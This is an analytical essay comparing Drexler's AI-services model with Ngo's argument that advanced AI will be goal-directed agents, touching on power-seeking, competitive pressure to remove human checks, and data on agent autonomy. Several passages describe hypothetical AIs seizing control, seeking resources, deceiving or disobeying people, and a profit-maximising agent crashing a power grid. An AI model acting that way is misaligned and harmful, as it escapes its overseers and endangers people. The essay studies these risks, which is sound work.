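# Drexler's AI services and Ngo's case that advanced AI will be agents

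## The claim that advanced AI will be agents, and Drexler's alternative

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity assume that the most advanced systems will be agents, which choose actions to bring about outcomes. Agency comes in degrees, and Richard Ngo and Eric Drexler disagree about how much of it advanced AI will have. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) that very capable AIs may well be agents with large goals of their own, and that this is a main source of the danger. Drexler had argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI can reach and pass human ability as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job. On his view, people could get what a powerful agent would provide without building one.

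Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, shared his text as a series of online documents between December 2016 and November 2018. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, published the collected version in January 2019. Drexler was responding to an older picture of superintelligence, especially the one in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a single system improves its own intelligence and then acts on the world in pursuit of some goal. Ngo published his report on 28 September 2020. He also found the older arguments inadequate, but he tried to build a stronger case that advanced AI could be dangerous.

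### The second species argument

Human intelligence let one species coordinate large societies, invent technology and so control the planet. If AIs become better than people at those things and do not obey them, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. *AGI safety from first principles* takes the name of its central argument from this comparison. Ngo restates the four premises at the end of the report:

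1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that is, much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals.
3. By default the goals will conflict with what people want, because human desires are complicated and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. How readily they would do so depends on the speed of AI development, how transparent and constrained the systems are, and how well humans cooperate.

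Drexler disputes premise 2, the agency premise, which is also the one Ngo trusts least. Ngo ranks the premises from most to least confident as 1, 4, 3, 2, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He grants that his reasoning about AI goals may rely too heavily on the human case, but argues that there is little else to reason from. Humans owe their success to both their intelligence and their "relentless drive to survive and thrive".

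The agency premise matters because intelligence alone would not lead an AI to seek power. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, resources and better technology, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals. *AGI safety from first principles* argues that this leads to power-seeking only in agents that have final goals large enough to benefit from power and that pursue the instrumental goals even when doing so leads to extreme outcomes. An AI with small goals, or one that follows instructions much as a calculator does sums, has no such reason to seek power.

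A reader objected that even a modest goal could justify extreme means, citing the stock example of an AI that seizes the world's resources to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Ngo replied in the discussion below his report that if putting a cup on a table somehow required world peace, he would forget about the cup rather than adopt world peace as a subgoal. Goals normally come with a context, he argued, and the dangerous ones carry a mental tag that reads "ignore context". He conceded that "large-scale" might be a bad word for this, since the danger depends partly on how an agent thinks about its goal. Two systems could therefore have the same stated goal and only one be dangerous, and a description of the task would not show which.

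### What makes a system an agent

To say what kind of system the premise is about, Ngo breaks agency into six abilities. Each is a spectrum.

- Self-awareness: the system's model of the world includes the system itself and the effects of its behaviour. An AI trained on abstract third-person data about physics might have an excellent model of the world in which it does not appear.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones. A question-answering system that only considers plans of the form "work out subproblem 1, then subproblem 2" has little of this ability.
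- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. A GPS navigator does this to a limited extent when it sends drivers around a traffic jam. A person who keeps a promise whatever comes of it does not.
- Scale: its choices respond to effects over large distances and long periods. An AI that cares only about small, nearby events may ignore what its actions lead to ten years on.
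- Coherence: the whole system works toward the single plan it judges best. People fall short of this when impulse and considered judgement pull in different directions.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change. An AI that can execute a plan drawn up by many other AIs, but cannot rethink it, would be weak here.

A calculator probably has none of the six traits. Most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as traditionally conceived, is an AI at human level on a wide range of tasks, and it would have all six. A very intelligent system can therefore fall short of full agency in many ways. Even a system with all six might be harmless if its goal were to remain subordinate to humans.

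Ngo also distinguishes the objective that designers or evolution selected a system to serve from any goal the system itself has, and the agency premise concerns the latter. Insects sustain complicated societies without understanding what their instincts are for. Similarly, an AI could trade shares brilliantly and gain a great deal of power for somebody without having that as a goal.

Ngo is less certain that training would produce such goals than a summary of his four premises would suggest. He describes agency as a set of capabilities which "won't arise without selection for it". He could imagine the language models of 2020 improving until they answered questions that no human can answer, without having any of the six traits. The human visual system, for example, does a lot of useful processing without being very goal-directed. He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills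 which seem hardest to people are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. If this holds, an AI that does scientific research may be easier to build than one with desires.

The argument that advanced AI will be agents starts from human history. People developed general intelligence because they had to pursue goals in an open-ended environment. The closest equivalent for AI is to train a system by reward in a complex simulated world, or perhaps through long conversations. Systems that think ahead will tend to do better there, so training would select for agency whether or not anyone intended it to.

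Developers cannot run training tasks as large or as long as the tasks they care about in the world, so an AI's large-scale goals would have to come from generalisation. An AI rewarded for gathering resources in a simulation might develop the goal of amassing as many resources as possible, anywhere. Some humans try to shape events centuries ahead, though evolution never selected anyone for caring about them. Ngo calls attempts to describe this process in AI "difficult and speculative", which seems right, because the human example shows that goals can extend beyond the conditions that formed them but is little evidence of how often they will. He was "very uncertain" which training methods would work best, and added that if several worked, economic pressure would favour the more agentic results.

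### Drexler's model, step by step

Drexler begins with how people make and use AI. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, presented at a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, he says that AI systems come from research and development and that they perform tasks. He describes research and development as itself a set of tasks to automate. In his model, automating them produces a technology that speeds up its own improvement, and this process leads to what he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

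Drexler defines a service as a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another piece of software. In a self-driving car, for instance, perception is a service to the components that steer. The word refers to the function, regardless of which system delivers it. Services typically deliver bounded results using bounded resources and time. An autonomous system that acts for no client is not providing a service, and Drexler thinks the language of goals fits such a system better.

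His argument about AI research is a short syllogism:

1. By hypothesis, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a piece at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that are not yet automated are human tasks.
3. Therefore advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research, a piece at a time.

In Drexler's account, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, could happen across a whole research system, without an agent or a central machine that rewrites itself. He pointed to work from 2017 in which AI systems searched for better neural-network designs and training algorithms within limits that humans had defined, and he expected humans to go on defining those limits for some time. The jobs that make up AI research are also loosely coupled, so someone who designs chips need not be able to build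 benchmarks or invent training algorithms, and the same is true of software that does these jobs.

The syllogism is valid and shows that rapid progress does not require a self-improving agent, but it doesn't rule out that people will use one. Step 1 assumes that AI will eventually do everything humans do, which a sceptic about AI would dispute. Someone who shares Ngo's worries would accept step 1 but still ask whether research will stay divided into separate jobs once a single system can do them all.

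Each service in Drexler's proposal is limited, but together the services can take on any task, because some of them develop new services. Drexler writes in his slides that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". When a client wants something that no existing service provides, some services interpret the request and ask for clarification, others suggest a design, and others build the system, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it.

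The AI services model also separates developing a system from using it. A highly capable AI need not keep changing itself, though people may assume it must because learning and competence come together in humans. Drexler asks the reader to imagine a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories but could still solve hard problems. This separation is ordinary practice in AI, because each released version can be fixed software. Developers of self-driving cars can pool a fleet's experience, train an improved version centrally and send it to every car. The cars do not need the machinery for building AI, and because each version is stable, developers can test it extensively before anyone relies on it.

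Drexler uses the example of language translation, a task that ends once the system has turned one piece of text into another. To do this perfectly for every kind of text, a system would need to know about human motives, history, chemistry, engineering and much else. In 2016, Google had a single system that translated between twelve language pairs, and researchers found that sentences with the same meaning clustered together inside it, whatever their language. Drexler argues that more knowledge of this kind would improve the translations without expanding the task. If developers optimise the system for both quality and efficiency, any computation it uses to acquire resources or protect itself is waste, which the optimisation tends to remove.

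Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it to warn that a superintelligent system might have a terrible goal. Drexler uses it to point out that such a system might instead have the goal of translating a sentence.

A narrow subject is not enough to make a task safe, however. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking to him around 1990 that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a very narrow subject, but Minsky's chess player has no limit on time or resources, and Drexler's model relies mainly on those limits to keep tasks safe.

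Drexler and Ngo both link power-seeking to the scope of a goal, and neither thinks that intelligence alone produces it. They differ over how much useful work has narrow scope. Drexler suggests that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, naturally bounded, though he calls it "an open question" how many resemble translation. Ngo's example of work with broad scope, in *AGI safety from first principles*, is the job of a chief executive, which he thinks would require an AI to weigh the worldwide consequences of its choices over years or decades.

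### The place of agents in the model

Drexler's alternative still includes AI agents. In the automation of AI research, he writes, agents are "useful products, not necessary components". He expects people to want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and he includes developing stable, task-focused agents among the services. He denies that progress depends on a general agent that modifies itself, or that such an agent would offer anything of value that services could not.

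Drexler also does not claim that services are inherently safe. People could combine them to build the sort of agent that Bostrom feared. Drexler says that the unintended emergence of problematic agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern". He also gives an example of a deliberately designed system that is trained by reward, has access to the internet and aims to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might crash a power grid to profit from a bet on falling share prices.

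The slides call the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and different evidence bears on each part. The sale of AI agents alone would not refute the description, because the model allows for agents as products. It would cast doubt on the description if broad, autonomous agents displaced combinations of services because they worked better. Even then, the prescription that developers should keep tasks bounded and systems separate for safety could still be right.

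### What both reject: the argument from utility functions

There might seem to be a quicker way to establish the agency premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns agents whose preferences satisfy a few conditions of consistency. For any such agent there is a utility function *u*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, such that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility:

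EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

The sum runs over all outcomes *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* given action *a*. On this argument, a superintelligent AI would presumably be consistent, so it would maximise some utility function, and a powerful maximiser would acquire whatever resources raise its score.

Drexler and Ngo both reject this, for much the same reason. An agent violates the theorem's conditions only if its choices fit no utility function, and Drexler shows that this is easy to avoid. An agent meets the conditions if it never acts, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once and so has no chance to be inconsistent. A translation system that works as a fixed function from text to text also meets them, however much it knows. Ngo likewise holds that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the framework "doesn't constrain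 our expectations about powerful AGIs". For example, any system perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact course of events the system brings about and 0 to every other, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict what the system will do next.

Drexler takes this as a reason to stop using the rational agent as the general model of an intelligent system. Ngo keeps the concept of an agent but defines it by how a system thinks, which leads him to his six traits. It is not clear that he fully escapes the old framework. One reader objected that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together describe "an optimizer in disguise", which still needs some objective to rank its plans by. Ngo replied that his account depends more on a system representing the values of its choices than on an explicit objective function, and that he did not know how much of an improvement this was.

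Without the theorem, the claim that advanced AI will be agents has to rest on evidence about how developers train AI and what people want from it. Neither Drexler in 2019 nor Ngo in 2020 could settle that by reasoning alone.

### Ngo's replies

Ngo responded to Drexler long before his own report appeared, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He posted it on his blog on 12 January 2019, after several months of conversations with Drexler, who also commented on drafts of the summary. Ngo was "broadly sympathetic" to the claim that AI services will be able to replace humans at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as a human lawyer does.

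Ngo's doubts were about what comes after that. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also worried that "service" might be as vague a term as "AGI". If a service need only do some useful computation, then each lobe of the human brain is a service, and together they make a human being with open-ended goals. Ngo therefore took Drexler's model to require that each service perform a specific, known task, and he directed much of his criticism at that requirement.

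Ngo's 2020 report, *AGI safety from first principles*, takes up the disagreement less openly. Ngo names Drexler in the section "Superintelligence", which contrasts making AI good at many tasks by optimising it for each one with making AI that applies earlier experience to new tasks. The section "Goals and Agency" never mentions Drexler, but its passages on economic pressure toward agents and on whether a group of AIs can itself be an agent answer two of his main claims.

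## Whether specialised services can match one general system

Drexler titled one section of his report "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He writes that people expect such agents for two reasons. Some think self-improving AI will almost unavoidably become an agent, and others think agents would be too valuable for anyone to resist building. He answers the first group with his account of automated AI research, in which no system has to rewrite itself. To the second, he replies that people want AI for the things it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem.

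No single service needs every ability that AI could have. People can meet demand for new services with a general way of adding abilities, which other services provide in CAIS. A general agent would need all the same functions in one opaque system, and Drexler found the rewards for combining them "difficult to see". When the functions are separate, developers can test a component by itself and reuse it elsewhere, and they can have independently built systems look for faults in each other's work.

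Part of this case is true by definition, because a range of services that lacked some ability would not be comprehensive. Drexler writes that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide services beyond the scope of CAIS either misunderstands the model or rejects it, perhaps as unfeasible. The definition doesn't settle whether people can build a comprehensive range of services, or whether it would work as well and as cheaply as one general system. Drexler expected somebody to build AGI as well "unless actively prevented", since many people want to and good AI services would make it easier.

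### How services would combine

Drexler models his AI services on human organisations. A company can do things that no employee could do alone, because its staff know different things and do different jobs. People can learn organic chemistry and financial management in parallel because neither subject depends much on the other. A chemical plant's manager has to coordinate both kinds of specialist but needs to know only a little of each subject. Drexler argues that if developers built a single system to do a complex task of this kind, they would reproduce the same divisions inside it, where nobody could see them.

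He also describes how software could find the right service for a task. AI systems often represent text, images and much else as long lists of numbers, or vectors, arranged so that similar things have similar vectors. Developers could train a system to place tasks and services in the same space. A request for a depth map of a city street, needed quickly, would then lie close to the services able to produce one. A common measure of closeness between a task vector *t* and a service vector *s* is cosine similarity:

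similarity(*t*, *s*) = (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors almost always score close to 0, so a clearly higher score suggests a match. Drexler cites a method that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor, and that the Chinese retailer Alibaba was already using to recommend products.

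Drexler described AI services as tiles that each cover part of a space of tasks. For tasks that fall into the gaps, he proposed metalearning, in which a system that has learned how to train other systems produces a new service on request, using some data, computing and time. If that fails, slower and more expensive AI research services take over. Because the services can cover every task between them, he saw less urgency in making any one of them broad. He also doubted that a single service could become very broad. He expected diminishing returns from extending one system across all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean on that scale.

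### Ngo's case for generalisation

Ngo's 2020 report contrasts two ways of making AI good at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise AI for each task separately, much as people had to design a new device for each use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, an AI draws on earlier experience to handle new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo associates the task-based approach with Drexler and doubts that it will scale as far as Drexler thinks. His main example of generalisation is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI described in a paper a month after Drexler's report came out. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in a large body of text, and it then achieved the best results of its time on many other language tasks without further training on them.

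These approaches lie on a spectrum, because people can divide up tasks in almost any way. For example, a game-playing AI might train only against itself and then face humans, who play differently. This could count as one task, or as two tasks with some generalisation between them.

Ngo expects the task-based approach to work well wherever data is plentiful, perhaps even for most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He thinks it will work poorly for a job like chief executive, which includes setting the company's direction, choosing whom to hire and writing speeches. Each of these tasks depends on the company's size and culture, its competitors, governments, and how all of them will change over decades. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial and reward, often needs billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. There are far too few chief executives to supply that much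 data, and Ngo thinks generating it by simulating a company and the world around it is virtually impossible.

Human executives can do their jobs without such data because they bring skills from evolution and childhood, which trained them on tasks quite unlike running a company. Ngo suggests that an AI could do something similar, for instance by learning to carry out instructions in a simulated world and then adapting quickly to a real job.

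Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, countered that narrow AIs could quickly train other narrow AIs for each new task, which is close to Drexler's idea of metalearning. Ngo allows that a "herculean research and engineering effort", assisted by task-based AIs, might one day train a superhuman chief executive directly, but he expects people to have built AIs that generalise well enough long before such an effort is possible. Gleave's proposal would save time and labour, though faster training does not by itself supply the missing data. A service that could train a good chief executive from a few examples would itself have to generalise from other tasks.

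### The cost of dividing the work

Ngo had raised a different obstacle in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He argued that many complex tasks do not split easily into separate parts, and gave writing that post as an example. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas through conversations and reading, and had to keep that impression in mind and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another service that wrote essays.

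Ngo allowed that an advanced AI might have parts, but he objected to requiring that humans specify, or even understand, what each part does and how the parts connect. He argued that people do not know how the best cognitive structures work, so a system that learns its own structure will usually do better. End-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system at once on the final result, was already beating other methods on fairly simple tasks.

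One of Drexler's own examples fits Ngo's point rather well. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component sends fragments of each sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. These "experts" specialise during training, in ways Drexler calls "peculiar". He rightly takes this as evidence that dividing labour helps even with a task that looks indivisible. But the experts acquired their specialities inside one system, without anyone assigning them, and they are very different from services that people can name, test and sell separately.

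Ngo also thought that services would tend to merge. Humans use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and if many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system. A system that could learn new tasks as fast as people do would be better still, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo concluded that such a system would no longer be a service but the sort of AGI people usually worry about. The efficiency argument is strong, but the conclusion goes further than the argument supports, because a system can learn quickly without having large goals of its own, as Ngo's later account of agency allows.

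Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar objection to Drexler. He argued that splitting a system into services would either fail to capture what makes intelligence powerful, making the separate "siloes" irrelevant, or leave one silo with enough AGI to bring back the whole problem of making it do what people want.

A defender of a related proposal, called an open agency architecture, accepted that one silo would contain that much AGI. In that design, formal specifications and automated checks would direct the silo toward the right objective. The defender also agreed that if the central problem is to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever, this design would avoid the problem rather than solve it. The reply is reasonable, but it means that safety would depend on the limits people place on a very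 capable system's task, rather than on each service having modest abilities.

Ngo's sympathy for parts of Drexler's model has caused some confusion about his own view. The blogger Scott Alexander described Ngo's position as similar to CAIS, and later printed Ngo's correction in *Open Thread 208*. Ngo wrote that Drexler's main focus is modularity, which Drexler claims leads to composite systems that are not dangerously agentic, whereas Ngo himself expects "unified non-modular AGIs".

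### What developers built

On this point, developers mostly went the way Ngo expected. The leading AI products run on foundation models, which are large models that a company trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post from 2023, explains this by cost. Its author had understood CAIS to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, but grants that Drexler may not have intended this. According to the post, that approach might have made sense with the small training budgets of 2018, but it is extremely wasteful if adequate performance takes 10^25 arithmetic operations.

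The post illustrates the saving with invented figures. Automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion with separate systems and about $1.1 trillion with the general model. Companies with separate systems would automate the most profitable tasks first and take a long time to reach the rest. With the general model, they could move quickly from automating almost nothing to almost anything. Real costs may not be split so unevenly, but the saving grows with every task that can draw on the same training.

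Only a few firms can afford to train the best foundation models, so most important AIs will descend from a handful of them. The post warns that faults in a base model might carry over to the models adapted from it. Sharing a base model also weakens a benefit Drexler saw in services, that they can check each other, because two systems built on the same base may have the same blind spots. Some specialisation remains, mainly because smaller models are cheaper to run. A company can compress a model that only has to translate, but it may want an AI chief executive to stay as general as possible.

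Drexler revisited his report in the same year. He thought its abstract model fitted reality "quite well", even though large language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology was translating, writing code and answering medical questions. In 2019 he had argued that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services. He now wrote that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)", because they suggested how one system could perform such a broad range of functions.

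Drexler came to think that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. But he still knew of "no persuasive argument" that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused agents. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to many roles through further training or written instructions.

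"Quite well" seems a generous assessment of CAIS. It can accommodate foundation models because it defines a service as a function, whichever system delivers it. But this flexibility means that CAIS doesn't predict whether specialised services or one general system will deliver those functions. Drexler was more definite in doubting how far a single system could generalise, and the evidence has gone against him.

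### Broad ability in bounded jobs

Drexler's report separately claims that a system with very broad knowledge can still do a bounded task, and this claim has held up better. In translation, the training data, the measure of success and the limits on resources define the task implicitly, so nobody has to define it formally. Drexler expected broad knowledge to be harmless in itself, even for jobs as large as engineering a city's transport. But he thought the same knowledge could create "enormous risks" if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit without constraint.

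One reader of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objected that the field could have become a modular world of AI services but had instead produced three big laboratories with three big models. The post's author agreed that the models were more general and less modular than Drexler had suggested, but replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was "just a bounded service". Human assistants also have very general abilities, and people still divide human work into jobs. Companies do build AI as the objection describes, but in 2023 most people were using it as a bounded service.

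Foundation models make the limits on a task less secure. In 2019 Drexler expected optimisation to leave the components of AI development systems with "no spare time to daydream about world domination". However, a general model used for translation keeps many abilities that the task does not need. Further training and written instructions keep it to the task, and in 2023 Drexler described the resulting focus as "flawed, but bounded". He noted that a language model could propose plans for world conquest if prompted.

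Drexler's later essays concentrate on how people use AI. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back over two years and 27 articles, he writes that "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity". He argues that people could steer even superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described Drexler's thinking in his newsletter as reframing AI "away from singular systems to an ecology" (*Import AI 441*, January 2026). The older idea of separately built abilities still has some support. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by someone who has followed his work for more than a decade, mentions the possibility that coordinated small models will outcompete large ones on narrow tasks. Even if they do, large models would still be ahead on work that needs breadth.

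In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues measured how often a single AI agent could complete a whole piece of work. They gave agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, but this first result is weak evidence of how later agents would do.

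The index does not compare a general agent with a well-coordinated team of specialised systems, so its scores do not show which works better. A freelance project is also a service in Drexler's sense, with a client, an agreed product and an end. An agent that did well on the index would show that one system can have broad ability, as Ngo expected, and that people can use it for bounded work, as Drexler thought. It would show much less about Ngo's example of a chief executive, whose work goes on for years and produces no finished file to compare with a professional's.

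## Whether competition pushes developers and users toward agents

A single general model can do its jobs as bounded services, so being general doesn't necessarily make it an agent with large goals. Whether it becomes one depends largely on what people want to buy and what their rivals do. Ngo expects competition to favour agents, while Drexler expects it to favour good services, with people still making the larger decisions.

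### Ngo's economic argument

The argument takes up only a few sentences of *AGI safety from first principles*. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. More than one way of training AI may be able to produce AGI, and some of these methods will produce more agentic systems than others.
2. The most agentic systems will be the most useful, above all for broad tasks, because nobody can train an AI in advance for everything that a broad task involves.
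3. Economic pressure will therefore push researchers toward the methods that produce the most agentic systems.

If only one method works, researchers have no choice of method, and that method determines how agentic AGI is. Ngo supports step 2 with the example of a question-answering system. A system that is only good at giving accurate answers might be much less useful than one with the goal of helping its users understand the world. The more agentic system might, for instance, point out that a user has asked the wrong question.

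Ngo expects competition to favor agents if alignment problems "don't become serious until we're close to AGI". Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend. If agents began to deceive or disobey people much earlier, they would be less useful, and buyers would have a reason to prefer less agentic systems. Ngo is predicting this outcome, not recommending it. He thinks most safety researchers would rather build less agentic AGIs first and use them to help align more agentic ones later.

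Ngo described one form of this pressure in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. Ngo expected the AIs to then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them. Someone might well give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other accounts of how AI could go wrong. In this scenario the company's owners supply the unbounded goal, so it doesn't matter whether training would have produced one.

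### Drexler's answer

Much of Drexler's reply was already in his report. He accepts that competition will drive people to hand over decisions that AI makes faster and better than they do. His examples are tactical, such as guiding missiles and trading shares at high speed, where a person who insists on approving each action will lose.

Drexler argues that strategic decisions are different because the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people may disagree about what counts as a good result. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a set of excellent options, and a leader under pressure could quickly scan them and choose by gut feeling. People can also approve a strategy in advance that allows for very fast responses. The United States, for example, has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for immediate retaliation. Drexler therefore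 expects senior decision makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

A list of options keeps people in control only if the options are good and described honestly. Drexler warned that competition might favour AI systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". Tactical decisions can also have large combined effects. In the "flash crash" of 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within an hour. Regulators counted high-speed trading without human supervision among the causes, though others credit it with the quick recovery.

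Drexler also disputes the claim that training for broad, useful skills will produce agents with large goals. He grants that AI may need to learn much as humans do, by exploring an open-ended world, to become generally intelligent, but he denies that human-like skills imply human-like goals. An AI could use curiosity, imagination and imitation to learn an unlimited range of bounded tasks, and he sees no reason why it would acquire anything like a person's life goals. He thinks people expect otherwise because every intelligent creature they know evolved under competition and learned from its own experience. He still considers such skills risky, since an AI that can act flexibly in the world could be used to fight wars or manipulate voters.

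### When a human check is worth its cost

A constructed example shows where Ngo and Drexler part ways over the chief executive. Suppose that a person checks an AI's decision before it takes effect. The check pays for itself while

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of an error without the check, *q* is the chance with it, *L* is the loss an error causes, and *c* is the cost of the check. All the figures below are invented.

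| Decision | Error the check removes | Loss from an error | Expected saving | Cost of the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 point (2% to 1%) | $5 | $0.05 | $2 | The check goes |
| Strategic | 2 points (10% to 8%) | $10 million | $200,000 | $20,000 | The check stays |
| Strategic, with a better AI | 0.1 points | $10 million | $10,000 | $20,000 | The check goes |

The routine case and the first strategic case match Drexler's account. In the last row, the stakes are just as high, but the person's check removes too little error to be worthwhile, which is Ngo's point. The check is no longer worthwhile once it removes less than 0.2 points of error.

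High stakes can keep a human check worthwhile for a while. If an error would lose $100 million, a person who lowered the chance of error by only 0.1 percentage points would still save an average of $100,000 per decision. But once the person makes the decisions worse, the check isn't worthwhile at any stakes. This has happened in chess, where human-computer teams did well for about a decade before the human became mostly a liability.

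The example leaves out laws that may require a person to approve some decisions, and liability, since a company may want someone to answer for a mistake. It also leaves out losses from delay and the wish of people in charge to stay in charge. More importantly, it assumes that a company knows its error rates. Strategic decisions are rare and their results can take years to appear, so a company may be unable to tell whether its chief executive removes two points of error or a tenth of a point. An error might also consist of the AI pursuing a goal that the owners don't share. This possibility is part of Drexler's case for keeping control. He thinks that ceding high-level decisions carries growing risks unless people are highly confident that the AI's choices will match their preferences.

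### Reasons other than efficiency

Drexler expected people to build AGI even if services made it unnecessary, because scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition would encourage them to develop AI agents with open-ended goals. He thought military and economic competition were stronger forces but did not in themselves require such agents.

Drexler hoped that people would have superhuman AI services before anyone built a dangerous agent, and that they could use the time to prepare strong defences. One critic doubted that people racing for strategic advantage would wait. Once the services existed, someone could connect one that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to the internet. If the first to do so could take over the world before others had prepared, the critic argued, many people would find that reason enough to try.

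A commentator defending Drexler replied that a general agent would not be much more capable than the services everyone else already had, so its owner would gain little. The critic answered that the world would then need no special defences against such agents, yet Drexler discusses those defences at length. The commentator eventually agreed that Drexler's arguments on this point were not strong enough to convince everyone. That seems fair, because Drexler's hope depends on a gap between services and agents, and he gives little reason to expect one.

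Fear of a rival can have the same effect as ambition. A commander who suspects that an enemy will automate slightly more of its forces, and so react faster, needs to be able to automate at least as much. If both sides reason this way, each has reason to prepare for full automation. However, armed forces test their weapons before relying on them, and nobody can be sure that a system that rewrites itself will still behave as it did when tested. That is a reason to avoid self-modifying AI, but a system that doesn't modify itself can also run a war without human approval.

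Profit is another motive for building agents. A critic of Drexler's later writing argued that AI services meet the needs of the productive economy but not those of an individual who simply wants more money. Such a person might pay a great deal for an agent that earns money by whatever means it finds, with hardly any supervision. Drexler had written in 2019 of the "possibility (or likelihood)" that people would build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, and gave "money-maximizers" as his example. This concession weakens his case more than the one about AGI does, because an agent that offers society nothing beyond what services could provide may still be worth having for its owner if other people bear the harm.

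The temptation to use agents may still be weaker than it looks. A writer sympathetic to Drexler gives the example of high-speed trading, where people are far too slow to approve each trade. Developers can do all the training and settle the strategy beforehand, then release a fixed system that reacts only to patterns in numbers. The writer would not want an AI to choose its own strategy for making money, because it might pick one that works until it collapses, as happened to the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998.

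He also compared AI with companies. The owner of a small pizza business can dictate every recipe, but an owner with thousands of employees has to let them use their own judgement, though the owner can still limit what they spend on long-term plans. Someone who invests in many companies usually gives up such control and rewards whichever ones promise the most profit. He concluded that people would probably put off the riskier kinds of delegation until months to a decade after AI services reached human level. He assumed that the leading developers would be fairly responsible, and he did not expect services under human control to stay competitive indefinitely.

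### How much autonomy people give AI

People and companies have taken up AI agents quickly. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic drew on about 400,000 sessions with its own coding agent, Claude Code, and found that users averaged 20 hours a week with it.

They also intervene less than they used to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times a person stepped in during a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Among users in general, new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. This matches the constructed example,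 in which people drop checks as those checks prevent fewer errors.

Anthropic also argued that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Yet even in the longest 0.1% of its turns, the agent worked for only about 42 minutes without stopping, and a typical turn took less than a minute. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because an AI may do five hours of human work much faster than a person would. Many users may also have no long tasks to give it.

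Google DeepMind has strong reasons to speed up its own research, but it still relied heavily on people in October 2026. Decrypt reported that although AI wrote most of the company's production code, about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. This fits Drexler's picture of people guiding AI development, at least for now. It does not show whether the company would keep people involved if they stopped improving the results.

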